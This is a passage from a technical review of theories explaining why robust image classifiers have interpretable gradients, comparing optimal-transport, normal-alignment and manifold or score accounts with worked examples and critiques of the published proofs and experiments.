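Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) had already proved this in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* for the networks used to train image generators. Their proof assumes that f is differentiable and that the plan never matches an image with itself.

The saliency map is now the difference between the image and its counterpart, scaled to length one. If the two-pixel image (5, 1) has the counterpart (1, 4), their difference is (4, −3) and the gradient is (0.8, −0.6). Another image has another counterpart, so its gradient can differ.

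The linear class difference is a special case. If one class is a shifted copy of the other, as with two Gaussians that share a covariance matrix, an optimal plan moves every image by the same vector. The gradient is then the class difference everywhere, whatever the covariance.

### The loss, term by term

The loss that Serrurier and his coauthors minimize over 1-Lipschitz networks is

E_ν[f(x)] − E_μ[f(x)] + λ E[max(0, m − y f(x))],

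where y is 1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative one. The first two expectations form the transport term. Minimizing it pushes the average outputs of the two classes as far apart as the constraint allows.

Training on the transport term alone can produce a poor classifier, because a large difference between the classes' average outputs doesn't guarantee that every image's output is on the correct side of zero. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization*, using two interlocking crescents of points. The classifier's outputs for the two classes overlapped, even though the classes were easy to separate.

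The hinge term, the last part of the loss, fixes this by penalizing every image whose output isn't at least m on the correct side, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Serrurier and his coauthors call m the margin, but strictly it is a target for the output. Meeting that target guarantees a margin of at least m.

With the hinge term, the loss still corresponds to a transport problem, but the plan may now move more than the usual amount of mass from some points, so it can give more weight to the closest pairs. The first proposition of the 2022 paper is that, under this modified plan, the gradient at x still points along the path to x's counterpart.

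The second proposition locates the boundary. If the classes are separated and f classifies them perfectly, then

x − f(x)∇f(x)

lies on the decision boundary. For a positive image, the output falls from f(x) to zero or below on the way to the counterpart, at a rate of one per unit of distance, so it reaches zero after a distance of exactly f(x). The Lipschitz bound rules out any closer boundary point. The margin is therefore equal to |f(x)|, and one step along the gradient gives the smallest possible adversarial perturbation.

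### Four points on a line

A small example, with figures calculated for this report, shows the effect of both terms. The positive class has 40% of its images at position 0 and 60% at position 7. The negative class has half of its images at position 1 and half at position 6.

The optimal plan matches 0 with 1 and most of 7 with 6, but 7 has a surplus of 10% that must go to 1. With the transport term alone, f(7) must therefore exceed f(1) by 6, and the outputs at 0, 1, 6 and 7 are 0, −1, 4 and 5, up to an additive constant. The negative images at 6 have a higher output than the positive images at 0, so no threshold separates the classes.

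Adding the hinge term with m = 0.5 and any λ above 0.5 changes the best outputs to 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. These outputs classify all four points correctly, which no linear classifier could do. The gradient is −1 at position 0 and +1 at position 7, because the counterparts lie in opposite directions. The formula puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 6.5, halfway between the members of each pair.

The example also shows that the published conditions do not guarantee correct classification. The 2022 paper requires m to be less than twice the smallest distance between the classes. That distance is 1 here, so m = 1.5 is allowed, but the best outputs are then −0.5, −1.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the classifier is wrong at 0 and 6. In their 2020 paper, Serrurier and colleagues require m to be below half the distance, which is stricter. But they place no condition on λ, and in this example a λ below 0.5 leaves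 position 0 on the wrong side however small m is. This affects the theory more than the experiments, which used values of λ from 5 to 500.

### From adversarial perturbation to counterfactual

Counterfactuals are meaningful changes to an input that flip the classifier's decision. Adversarial perturbations of ordinary networks also flip it, but they look like noise, so Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, needed another method to turn them into counterfactuals without altering the classifier.

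The transport account needs no such repair, because the smallest adversarial perturbation is already the first part of a path that ends at an image of the other class. It also offers a reason why the saliency map follows the outline of a particular dog, since the gradient is proportional to x − z and the dog's outline is in x. By the same reasoning, the outline of the counterpart z should also be visible, with the opposite sign.

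But a counterpart needn't be a natural edit of the original. The transport plan minimizes the average pixel-by-pixel distance over all pairs, so it may match a person without glasses with a different person who wears them. The match also may not be the nearest image in the other class.

The illustrations in the 2022 paper also go beyond the second proposition. To make the changes to faces visible, Serrurier and his coauthors moved the images by 5, 10 or 20 times f(x)∇f(x), well past the predicted boundary. The theory guarantees that the counterpart lies along this line at a distance of at least |f(x)|, but it doesn't specify how much farther.

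### What the experiments found

In the simplest test, the two classes were points on two concentric Koch snowflakes, closed curves with a jagged, fractal outline. After training, the points x − f(x)∇f(x) fell on the network's boundary, as the second proposition predicts. This result is encouraging, but the test covered only two dimensions.

The 2020 experiments are more informative about the loss, because they compared 1-Lipschitz networks trained with different losses to detect eyeglasses in photographs of faces. For the network with the transport loss, attacks drew structure around the eyes of people without glasses and tended to erase the glasses of people who wore them. For similar networks trained with only a hinge loss or with a standard log loss, the perturbations were visible but hard to interpret. This suggests that the Lipschitz constraint alone isn't enough to make perturbations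 interpretable. However, the network with the transport loss was also the most robust. Under a PGD attack with a Euclidean budget of 5, it kept 69.8% accuracy, against 34.9% with the hinge loss and 48.0% with the log loss. Each attack stopped just beyond the decision boundary, so this network's perturbations may have been easier to read partly because they were larger.

The 2022 paper tested saliency maps directly. One test, μFidelity, replaces random sets of image patches and correlates the resulting drop in the output with the importance the map gives them. With uniform noise as the replacement, the plain gradient's correlation on ImageNet was 0.240 for the transport-trained network and 0.004 for an unconstrained one. The correlations were 0.244 and 0.052 on a mustache-detection task, but only 0.091 and 0.080 on cats and dogs. The transport-trained network's maps were also more stable when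 the image changed slightly.

Other tests were less favorable. One test adds pixels to a blank image in order of importance and tracks the output. In this test, the plain gradient ranked last of six explanation methods for the transport-trained network on the mustache task. On BlockMNIST, fewer than 1% of the top 5% of pixels fell in the uninformative block for both transport and adversarial training, compared with 42.5% for an ordinary network. Among the top 30% of pixels, the share was 32.9% for transport training, slightly worse than the 29.9% for adversarial training.

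Serrurier and his coauthors compared each network's saliency maps with ClickMe, a dataset of human importance maps for about 200,000 ImageNet images. They computed the rank correlation between the network's maps and the human maps, then divided it by the average agreement between people.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Agreement with human maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 0.33 |
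| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 74.8% | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50 trained to match human maps | 77.0% | 0.44 |
| Transport-trained ResNet-50 | 67.0% | 0.54 |
| Larger transport-trained ResNet-50 | 70.0% | 0.57 |

The transport-trained networks matched people more closely than any of the 100 or so other networks compared, including one trained to match them. The adversarially trained network did no better than the ordinary one, so robust training alone apparently doesn't improve the match. But the transport-trained networks differed from the ordinary ones in their activation functions, pooling and normalization as well as their loss, and any of these could affect the gradient.

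Maps that agree with people are also not necessarily useful to them. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), coauthor Thomas Fel's thesis, repeats the agreement result but describes the findings as preliminary. In a separate study in the thesis, with 1,150 participants, how much importance maps helped people understand a classifier varied widely across three realistic tasks.

The drop in accuracy depends on the task. It was negligible on Fashion-MNIST, two percentage points on cats and dogs (96% against 98%), and six to nine points on ImageNet. Training took three to six times as long.

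### How close training comes to the theorem

The propositions hold at the exact minimum of the loss. In *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?*, Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev (2022) tested how close trained networks get to this minimum, using pairs of distributions with known correct gradients. They trained on the transport objective without a hinge term. On distributions built from CIFAR-10-like images, networks trained with a penalty on gradient length reached a cosine of 0.92 to 0.94 with the correct gradient, an angle of roughly 20 degrees. Networks constrained only by dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value reached about 0.35, or 70 degrees. No method reliably estimated the transport distance.

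Korotin and his coauthors tested the design closest to that of Serrurier and his coauthors, with orthogonal weights and sorting, in up to 128 dimensions but not on images. It did about as well as the gradient penalty, whose cosine at 128 dimensions dropped from 0.92 to 0.56 as the problems became more complicated. Training can therefore recover much of the transport direction, but isn't guaranteed to.

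Finite datasets cause two more difficulties. *Primal-Dual Wasserstein GAN* (2018) proves that where the gradient exists, all of an image's counterparts lie in the same direction from it, so if the plan matches an image with counterparts in different directions, the ideal f has a kink there and no gradient. A new photograph, meanwhile, may not lie on any path between matched training images. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) shows with small examples that the output is guaranteed to change at the full rate only between matched points. Elsewhere, the saliency map depends on how the network interpolates.

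The theory fits worst on ImageNet, the source of the human-agreement result. ImageNet has a thousand classes, and the researchers changed the loss to give more weight to each image's strongest rival classes. They set λ to 500 and m to 0.05, so the hinge term dominated and the target output was tiny. They acknowledge that following the gradient doesn't produce meaningful counterfactuals there, and suggest that transport between so many classes may be too complex. So although the better saliency maps on ImageNet are real evidence about these networks, they only weakly support transport as the reason.

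Larger networks could make a better test possible. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled 1-Lipschitz networks to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet and raised certified accuracy, the share of images with a correct and guaranteed prediction, by up to 8% at a radius of 1. They evaluated accuracy and guarantees, which do not depend on what the gradient looks like. Researchers could separate the effect of the loss from that of the architecture by training one such network with the transport term and another without it, then comparing each network's gradients with the directions to matched images.

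Even a clear success there would not explain the original observation about adversarial training. That method doesn't limit the gradient's length to 1 everywhere, and its loss has no transport term, so the proof doesn't show that its gradients point towards a counterpart.

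## The normal-alignment account: gradients that match training points where there is no manifold

In the margin account, a short gradient can still have any amount of noise perpendicular to the image. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting the gradient's length can also determine its direction. Under the paper's conditions, the training loss is lowest when the gradient at each training image is a multiple of that image, so the saliency map is a clean copy of it. The proof does not require a data manifold or a counterpart in another class, but it covers only training images.

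### Templates and sparse data

A classifier with C classes has C logits, each with its own gradient. Stacking these gradients as rows gives the Jacobian J, and close to an image x the output is Jx + b, where b is a list of offsets, one per class. A classifier is normal-aligned if, at every training point xᵢ,

J = cᵢxᵢᵀ,

where cᵢ is a column of C numbers. Every row is then a multiple of the training image. For the two-pixel image (3, 4) and the column (2, −1), the two gradients are (6, 8) and (−3, −4). The first is a brighter copy of the image and the second a negative of it. Changes perpendicular to the image have no first-order effect on any logit.

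Walker and his coauthors compare this to a matched filter, a tool from radar and sonar. A receiver takes the inner product of the incoming signal with each stored template and picks the one with the largest result. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a template of fixed length gives the largest inner product when it is parallel to the signal. A normal-aligned classifier has a template parallel to each training image.

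Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, had already described ReLU networks as banks of matched filters whose templates are the gradients and therefore change from image to image. They also showed that if the templates' length is limited, the ideal ones are multiples of the training image. The templates of their ordinary networks looked "rather incoherent", although they gave high inner products for the correct class.

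The offsets can matter as much as the templates. Balestriero and Baraniuk trained a CIFAR-10 network with biases and batch normalization. It classified 80.6% of test images correctly, but only 34.6% when they left the offsets out of the prediction. A network trained without biases or batch normalization reached 76.0% using its templates alone.

"Sparse" has two meanings in the 2026 paper. Informally, data are sparse if there are too few points to trace a manifold, or if no continuous surface could exist, as in modular addition, where the inputs are pairs of whole numbers and nothing lies between 3 and 4. Formally, a dataset is sparse with respect to a family of models if the family includes normal-aligned classifiers whose loss at each training point can change without affecting the loss at the others.

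The formal condition is much easier to meet. Walker and colleagues construct a two-layer network for images of length 1, with one hidden unit per training image. Unit i computes

ReLU( ⟨xᵢ, z⟩ − (1 + mᵢ)/2 )

for an input z, where mᵢ is the largest inner product between xᵢ and any other training image. The unit outputs (1 − mᵢ)/2 at its own image and zero at all the others. The gradient at xᵢ therefore contains only xᵢ, and the output weights of unit i control the loss at that image alone. So any finite set of distinct images, once rescaled to length 1, is sparse with respect to a wide enough network of this kind, and that includes all of ImageNet.

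Density instead affects how large the output weights in this solution must be. If mᵢ is 0.5, the unit outputs 0.25 and needs an output weight of 4 to produce a logit of 1. If mᵢ is 0.98, it outputs 0.01 and needs a weight of 100. A penalty on weight size therefore makes this solution hard to learn when training images are close together.

### The two theorems

Theorem 1 assumes that the dataset is sparse in the formal sense and that the loss is a convex, non-negative and differentiable function of the network's outputs. It also limits the size of the Jacobian and offsets at every training point:

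‖J‖² + ‖b‖² ≤ α,

where ‖J‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries. The theorem states that the classifier with the lowest training loss is then normal-aligned, and that cᵢ depends only on the label and length of xᵢ.

The published proof uses Lagrange multipliers, but Cauchy–Schwarz gives a shorter argument. A logit ⟨g, x⟩ + b is the inner product of the extended vectors (g, b) and (x, 1). To produce an output t, (g, b) must have squared length at least t²/(‖x‖² + 1), with equality only when it is a multiple of (x, 1). Any part of g perpendicular to x uses some of the squared-length allowance without changing the output. Removing that part leaves room for a stronger template, which can lower the loss. Because the data are sparse, the template can change this way at one training point without raising the loss at the others.

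The argument works only if minimizing the loss uses all of the allowed length. With cross-entropy it always does, since a larger lead for the correct class always lowers the loss. With squared error, the loss is zero once the correct logit reaches 1 and the others 0. For the image (3, 4), this takes a squared length of only 1/26, or about 0.04, and any larger limit leaves room for perpendicular noise that doesn't raise the loss. The published proof treats the limit as an equality, so for squared error the theorem needs a tight limit. A penalty on the Jacobian avoids the problem because any extra length adds to the loss.

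With cross-entropy, the optimal gradient of the correct logit is a positive copy of the image. The optimal gradient of every other logit is a negative copy, 1/(C − 1) as strong, or one-ninth with ten classes. In the margin account, adding the same pattern to every logit's gradient could change the saliency map without changing any prediction. The limit on gradient length removes this ambiguity, because the added pattern would count toward the limit.

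Theorem 2 is about robustness. It treats the classifier as affine around a training point x with label y, and compares all affine classifiers that get x right and satisfy

|b_y − b_c| / ‖J_y − J_c‖ ≤ λ

for every rival class c, where J_y and J_c are rows of the Jacobian. Without such a condition, the most robust classifier would be one with constant outputs, which no perturbation can change. The theorem states that the normal-aligned classifier from Theorem 1 has the greatest possible distance to its nearest boundary.

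Let w be the difference between the two gradients and β the difference between the two offsets. The distance to the rival's boundary is

(⟨w, x⟩ + β) / ‖w‖ ≤ ‖x‖ + λ.

By Cauchy–Schwarz, the two sides are equal only if w is a positive multiple of x and β = λ‖w‖. The first requirement is alignment. The second doesn't quite fit Theorem 1, whose optimal rows are multiples of (x, 1), so β/‖w‖ = 1/‖x‖. The Theorem 1 classifier is therefore the most robust only when λ = 1/‖x‖. If λ is larger, a classifier with larger offsets does better, and if λ is smaller, the condition excludes the Theorem 1 classifier. The saliency map is unaffected, because the most robust w is parallel to x for every λ.

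Walker and his coauthors argue that the condition on λ arises naturally, because weight decay limits the offsets and the gradient must supply the rest of the lead. They tested this by adding a Jacobian penalty to adversarial training on 1,000 MNIST digits. The Jacobians shrank to zero only under strong penalties, and accuracy then dropped sharply.

Theorem 2's distance is a linearized margin, and the real margin may be far smaller. For the image (3, 4) and λ = 0.2, the theorem gives a distance of 5.2, which puts the boundary beyond the all-zero image. But a classifier's boundary must pass between x and every image it assigns to another class, and some of those are likely to be closer than 5.2. Alignment alone doesn't guarantee a large margin either. In the two-layer construction with mᵢ = 0.98, the gradient is perfectly aligned, but a perturbation of length 0.01 switches the unit off and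 makes all the logits equal. The offset in that construction is negative, the opposite of what Theorem 1 requires.

### Why the noise stays, and what removes it

The proof of Theorem 1 describes the best classifier, not how training reaches it. To explain the training, Walker and colleagues look at which parts of the gradient affect the loss. Suppose a network without biases has the gradient g at x, and g includes a component u perpendicular to x. Since ⟨u, x⟩ = 0, the output and the loss at x are the same with or without u, so ordinary training does not penalize u.

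For the earlier image (3, 4) and a two-class output of ⟨g, x⟩, the gradients (0.6, 0.8) and (3, −1) both give an output of 5. The second gradient is the first plus three times (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the image. This addition lowers the gradient's cosine with the image from 1 to 0.32 and the margin from 5 to 1.58. If training adjusts g directly, every step adds a multiple of (3, 4), so the perpendicular part stays at 3. The cosine can still rise if the parallel part grows, but reaching 0.95 would require an output of about 45, where the logistic loss is practically flat.

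Perturbing the image distinguishes the two gradients. A perturbation e changes the output by ⟨g, e⟩, which also depends on the perpendicular part of g. If e is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ at each pixel, the average squared change is σ²‖g‖², which is 10σ² for the noisy gradient and σ² for the clean one. Penalizing this average divided by σ² therefore penalizes the squared length of the gradient, or ‖J‖² when there are several classes. The penalty shrinks both parts of g, but the loss restores only the parallel part. If each step shrinks the perpendicular part by 10% while the loss holds the parallel part at 1, the cosine reaches 0.99 after 30 steps.

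Adversarial training can do the same in this example. The worst perturbation of length 1 reduces the output from 5 to 4 for the clean gradient and to 1.84 for the noisy one, so the loss under attack depends on the perpendicular part of the gradient. The margin account lacks this step, so it doesn't explain why the noise would disappear.

The mechanism depends on sparsity, because a direction perpendicular to one image usually isn't perpendicular to the others. A linear classifier has the same gradient for all images, so u would affect how well it fits the other images. It might even improve the fit, as the noisy weights did in Tanay and Griffin's hard-margin SVM. The argument holds without the sparsity assumption only when the noise is perpendicular to every training image, as in the two-layer networks that Melamed and her coauthors studied.

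How the noise enters training also matters. An earlier paper, *GrokAlign* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2025), compared the Jacobian penalty with what it calls adversarial training. That method comes from *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (Tan and Huang, 2023) and adds random Gaussian noise to the inputs instead of searching for the worst perturbation. The noise had almost no effect on alignment. The most negative and most positive cosines between training digits and rows of the Jacobian were −0.25 and 0.28 at baseline, −0.25 and 0.27 with noise, and −0.51 and 0.48 with the penalty.

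One possible reason is that the noise was weak, with a standard deviation that fell to 0.03 as training accuracy rose. If the loss is cross-entropy, another possible reason is that small changes in the output barely affect the loss once the network is confident, whereas the penalty acts on the output directly. Either way, adding noise to training images does not reliably remove the perpendicular part. This comparison also provides no evidence about real adversarial training.

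### Augmentation and capacity

To measure alignment, Walker and colleagues find the input direction to which the Jacobian responds most strongly, take the absolute cosine between that direction and the image, and average over the training points. A second measure, the effective rank, is 1 when the Jacobian responds to only one direction. If the effective rank is high, the maps for individual logits could still be noisy even when the alignment score is high.

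If alignment is a response to sparse data, it should fall as the data become denser. Walker and his coauthors trained a four-layer network on 2,000 MNIST digits, augmented with random rotations, shifts and added noise. Alignment fell as they strengthened the augmentation.

This result agrees with the prediction, but the experiment varied rotations, shifts and noise together, so it can't show which one lowered the alignment. Small rotations and shifts barely change an image's length, so they move it in directions nearly perpendicular to itself, and a classifier with a normal-aligned gradient doesn't respond to such moves to first order. They don't rule out alignment directly, but each altered copy needs its own template, which takes capacity. The added noise should have increased alignment by helping to remove the gradient's perpendicular components.

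A second experiment used wide residual networks trained adversarially on subsets of CIFAR-10. For a fixed amount of data, larger networks were more aligned, as the theory predicts. This result is more relevant to saliency maps because the networks were robust image classifiers, but the experiment didn't compare them with ordinary ones. Larger networks may also have been more robust for other reasons.

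Measurements inside robust CIFAR-10 networks are less encouraging. Walker et al. measured alignment using the sum of the Jacobian's rows and found that it increased towards the later layers. Alignment was therefore stronger between a late layer's values and the gradient with respect to them than between pixels and the saliency map. But the sum is an awkward measure for networks trained with cross-entropy, because the rows of the ideal Jacobian add up to zero.

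### Grokking

Grokking is delayed generalization, in which a network fits its training data early but does well on test data only after much more training. Walker and colleagues expected a Jacobian penalty to shorten the delay, because they connect changes in alignment with the stage at which a network starts to learn features. The table gives the average number of epochs (passes through the training data) networks needed to reach a chosen level of test performance, over ten runs per task.

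| Task | Ordinary training | With the Jacobian penalty |
|---|---|---|
| XOR of two inputs among 39,998 noisy ones | 148 | 97 |
| Parity of three bits out of 40 | 2,000 | 101 |
| MNIST, cross-entropy loss | 2,070 | 329 |
| MNIST, squared-error loss | 7,630 | 1,170 |
| Addition modulo 61 | 265 | 166 |

All five improvements were statistically significant, and neither of two rival methods helped as consistently. But the results are stronger evidence about the gradient's length than about its direction. To produce grokking on MNIST, the researchers trained on only 1,024 digits and multiplied the initial weights by 4, which makes the Jacobian very large from the start. A penalty that shrinks the Jacobian may just undo the cause of the delay. Walker and colleagues also found in their 2025 paper that holding the Jacobian at a high norm prevented generalization.

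Penalizing only the perpendicular part of the Jacobian would separate the two explanations better. Walker and his coauthors tried this on MNIST in 2026, and it produced less alignment and robustness than penalizing the whole Jacobian, although in theory it targets misalignment more directly. In the 2025 experiments, the penalty didn't speed up a one-layer transformer's learning of modular addition unless they froze the matrices that convert numbers into vectors and back.

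### Tabular data

Tables of unrelated measurements, such as a bank customer's age and account balance, have no obvious manifold. For these tables, Walker and colleagues used a different kind of model, the recursive feature machine. It compares a new point with the training points, using a matrix of feature weights that it updates from its own Jacobians. If those Jacobians were normal-aligned, the matrix would be a weighted sum of the products xᵢxᵢᵀ. They therefore initialized the matrix to the covariance matrix of the data, which has a similar form, instead of the identity matrix.

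Average alignment on the training points rose from 0.31 to 0.38. The success rate of attacks on correctly classified test points fell from 71.6% to 68.3%, and accuracy fell from 84.9% to 83.2%. Multiplying average accuracy by the average failure rate of the attacks suggests that the share of test points still classified correctly after the attack rose from about 24% to 26%.

The differences are statistically significant but small, and they vary a lot between datasets. The standard deviation of the change in attack success was more than four times the average change. Starting from the covariance matrix also changes which points the model treats as similar, so the gain in robustness may not come from alignment.

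### Images outside the training set

Neither theorem constrains the gradient anywhere except at the training points, and the two-layer construction shows how much freedom that leaves. Unit i responds to a new image z only if ⟨xᵢ, z⟩ is greater than (1 + mᵢ)/2. When mᵢ is 0.5, a new image of length 1 needs a cosine above 0.75 with the stored one. If a unit responds, the saliency map is a copy of that unit's training image; otherwise the map is blank.

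In any normal-aligned ReLU network, the gradient is constant within each affine region. If a new image falls in the same region as a training image, its saliency map therefore shows the training image, and resembles the new image only as much as the two images resemble each other.

Smoother models behave differently. Walker and colleagues derive the gradient for a classifier that adds up Gaussian bumps around stored centers τₖ. For class c it is

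∇f_c(x) = 2γ Σₖ w_ck φₖ(x) (τₖ − x),

where φₖ(x) = exp(−γ‖x − τₖ‖²) is the height of bump k, w_ck is its weight and γ sets its width. A new image does appear in its own saliency map here, but with a negative sign whenever the logit is positive, and together with a blend of the stored centers. On artificial data with ten dimensions, training brought this model closer to normal alignment.

The experiments don't settle the question for photographs. Both Walker papers report alignment on training points but test robustness on new ones. The 2025 paper found that the Jacobian penalty improved accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 test images, so some of the benefit carries over to new images, though the alignment may not. *DeepDefense* explicitly rewarded alignment during training, but much of that alignment was lost on test images.

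Robust ImageNet classifiers also seem to be far from the theoretical optimum. Normal alignment requires a cosine of 1 between gradient and image at every training point, whereas the margin account's estimate for a robust network was close to zero. The mechanism may still remove some noise from these classifiers' gradients, but the remaining gradient can't be mainly a copy of the image.

Neither paper includes human judgments of saliency maps. The 2025 paper shows the sum of the logit gradients for a few CIFAR-10 training images, and these pictures look more like the originals with the penalty. A more informative experiment would compute maps for held-out photographs and compare each map with its photograph and with the most similar training image. A closer match to the training image would suggest that the network had stored templates. These theorems would not explain a closer match to the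 held-out photograph.

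## What manifold and score accounts say, and where the predictions part

The normal-alignment theorems constrain the gradient only at training images. Manifold and score accounts derive the gradient from the distribution of images, so they also apply to new images. Because these accounts overlap with the geometric ones in several places, much of the evidence for one kind also fits the other. Their predictions differ most for features that vary little within a class but help distinguish the classes.

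### Sensitivity on and off the manifold

Suppose images lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than pixel space. The directions along this surface at an image x form the tangent space at x. Changing a photograph so that a dog's head is turned slightly moves the image roughly along the surface, while adding static moves it off. Any gradient g at x is the sum of a part in the tangent space and a perpendicular part, g_off.

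Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, prove that for very weak noise

‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖² = E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²].

Here f is the network's output for one class, u is Gaussian noise of equal strength at every pixel, and u_off is the part of u perpendicular to the tangent space. The left side is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold. The right side divides the response to off-manifold noise by the response to all the noise. A model is off-manifold robust when this ratio is small.

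The proof uses the same first-order result as the noise argument in the normal-alignment account. The average squared change in the output is σ²‖g‖² for the full noise and σ²‖g_off‖² for its off-manifold part, so σ² cancels in the ratio. If the manifold runs along the first of two pixels and the gradient is (3, 1), both sides equal 1/10. For stronger noise, the result depends on how curved the manifold is, because a large step off one part of it may land on another.

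This equivalence holds whether or not the network is trained, as does the equality between margin and alignment in bias-free networks. The theorem shows that off-manifold robustness and having gradients close to the tangent space are the same property, so neither explains the other. Zaher and colleagues, who build on the manifold account, write instead that off-manifold robustness forces gradients to lie close to the tangent space. To explain the alignment, we need to know why robust training would reduce off-manifold sensitivity in particular.

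### The gradient of a Bayes-optimal classifier

The score at an image x is ∇log p(x), the gradient of the log-density. A class score is the same gradient for the images of one class i, ∇log p(x|i). Srinivas and colleagues use class scores to work out the gradient an ideal classifier would have.

A Bayes-optimal classifier computes the true probability of each class from the true distributions. It is undefined off the manifold, where every density is zero, so they assume a slightly noisy distribution that is positive everywhere. Bayes' rule, with equally common classes, then gives

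∇log p(i|x) = ∇log p(x|i) − Σⱼ p(j|x) ∇log p(x|j).

The gradient is the score of class i minus a weighted average of all the class scores, so anything the class scores have in common cancels.

This leads to their second theorem, that the gradient lies on the signal manifold, the discriminative part of the data manifold. To define it, they mask as few pixels as possible so that the remaining pixels have the same distribution in every class. The masked pixels are the signal and the rest are the distractor, such as the background when the task is to tell cats from dogs. They also hypothesize that gradients look meaningful to people if and only if the gradients lie on the signal manifold. Srinivas and colleagues point out that with many diverse classes, backgrounds may also carry information about the label, leaving no distractor to separate out.

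The proof needs two assumptions that can fail. One is that the class scores are tangent to the data manifold. In Tanay and Griffin's half-noise problem, the images within each class vary only in their left half, but the ideal gradient lies entirely in the right half. It marks the signal pixels correctly, yet it is perpendicular to the manifold of each class. A manifold that also included the gray images between black and white would contain this direction, but the data include no such images.

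The proof also assumes that the distractor's part of the score is the same for every class. This can fail even when the distractor pixels have the same distribution in every class, because they may be correlated with the signal. Suppose two pixels both have variance 1 and covariance 0.5, and the class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The second pixel has the same distribution in both classes, but the most accurate weights are proportional to (1, −0.5). The second pixel might show the lighting, which a classifier can subtract from the first. The formula for the best classifier under attack gives (1, −0.25) when c = 1, and the second weight approaches zero as c grows. In this example, robustness removes an irrelevant background from the map, while Bayes-optimality would keep it.

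### Why robust training might reduce off-manifold sensitivity

Common robust training methods treat all directions alike, so it isn't obvious why they would favor the manifold. The first argument from Srinivas and colleagues is that the rest of the training objective does not treat directions alike. A gradient penalty splits into two parts,

λ‖g‖² = λ‖g_on‖² + λ‖g_off‖²,

where g_on is the part of the gradient in the tangent space. The classification loss depends only on outputs at images, which lie on the manifold. Reducing g_on makes it harder to fit the labels, while reducing g_off costs nothing, provided that the network can change one without the other. The normal-alignment account relies on the same mechanism, but there the loss protects only the direction of a single training image instead of a whole tangent space.

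If the argument is right, off-manifold sensitivity should fall first, and any later fall in on-manifold sensitivity should come with lower accuracy. To test this, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a gradient penalty, with noisy images, or with PGD attacks. They estimated a 128-dimensional tangent space at each image using an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and then reconstructs them. Networks with little or no robust training responded more strongly to off-manifold perturbations than to on-manifold ones of the same length. As robust training became stronger, the off-manifold response fell while the on-manifold response stayed roughly constant. Eventually the on-manifold response fell too, and accuracy dropped sharply. All three training methods produced this pattern.

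The order of events supports the argument, but the measurements don't show that most of the gradient lies on the manifold. The estimated manifold has 128 of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, which leaves 2,944 off it, 23 times as many. To first order, if the model responded equally to random on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations of the same length, the off-manifold part of the gradient would have 23 times the squared length of the on-manifold part. For the two parts to be equally long, the typical on-manifold response would have to be about 4.8 times the off-manifold one.

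### Why a robust gradient might approximate the score

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, proposed reading a classifier's logits as the logarithms of unnormalized densities. The implied joint density of image x and class i is exp(Ψᵢ(x))/Z, where Z is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Since Z doesn't depend on x, the gradient of the logit is exactly the class score of the implied density. (This requires a finite Z, which a bias-free ReLU network can't provide, because scaling up an image scales up a positive logit without limit.)

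The implied density need not resemble the real one. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, hypothesized that gradients become more interpretable when it does. To bring the two closer, they used score matching, which minimizes

E[ tr(∇²log p(x|i)) + ½‖∇log p(x|i)‖² ],

where p is the implied density and tr(∇²log p) is the sum of its logarithm's second derivatives. The second term is a gradient penalty, much like the one used for robustness, and they conjectured that adversarial training has similar effects to score matching. But the resemblance covers only half of the objective. The first term rewards a density that peaks at real images, and without it a completely flat density would be the best solution.

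Another obstacle, also present in the margin account, is that adding the same function to every logit changes all the class scores but no prediction. Bojan and colleagues argue that the gradients of robust classifiers are hard to change arbitrarily because the attacks used in training depend on them. That argument applies to the gradient of the loss, which the attacks follow, but not to the gradient of a single logit. The added function cancels in the loss on both attacked and clean images, so adversarial training doesn't determine it.

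Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, offer a more direct mechanism. They define energy as the negative of a logit, so likely images have low energy. During adversarial training on CIFAR-10, attacks raised the energy of the correct class, and each weight update lowered it again at the attacked image. Repeating this makes energy low across a wide region around real images. Adding random noise to images also raises their energy, but less efficiently. Networks trained with noise at a level of 24/255 could generate recognizable cars, birds and ships, but at 8/255 the objects were hard to make out.

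This explains why following a robust gradient from far away leads towards realistic images. It explains less about saliency maps, because they show the slope at the image itself, and a flat basin has almost no slope there. Adversarial training also differs from ordinary density estimation. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) describes energy-based training as giving adversarial samples higher energy than real images, but Zhu and colleagues found that adversarial training lowers the energy of adversarial samples. If a robust classifier learns a density at all, that density is probably a blurred version of the real one.

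### Where the accounts agree: data in a linear subspace

The second argument from Srinivas and colleagues concerns linear classifiers whose training images all lie in a flat subspace through the origin. Any component of the weight vector orthogonal to the span of the images doesn't change the outputs on the data, but makes the vector longer. Weight decay, a penalty on ‖w‖², therefore removes it. The best weight vector is then a linear combination of the training images, so off-manifold perturbations don't change the classifier's output.

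Melamed and colleagues calculated how quickly this happens in their two-layer ReLU networks. With step size η and penalty strength λ, the part of each weight vector outside the subspace shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλ at every step. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, for example, it falls tenfold every 46,000 steps.

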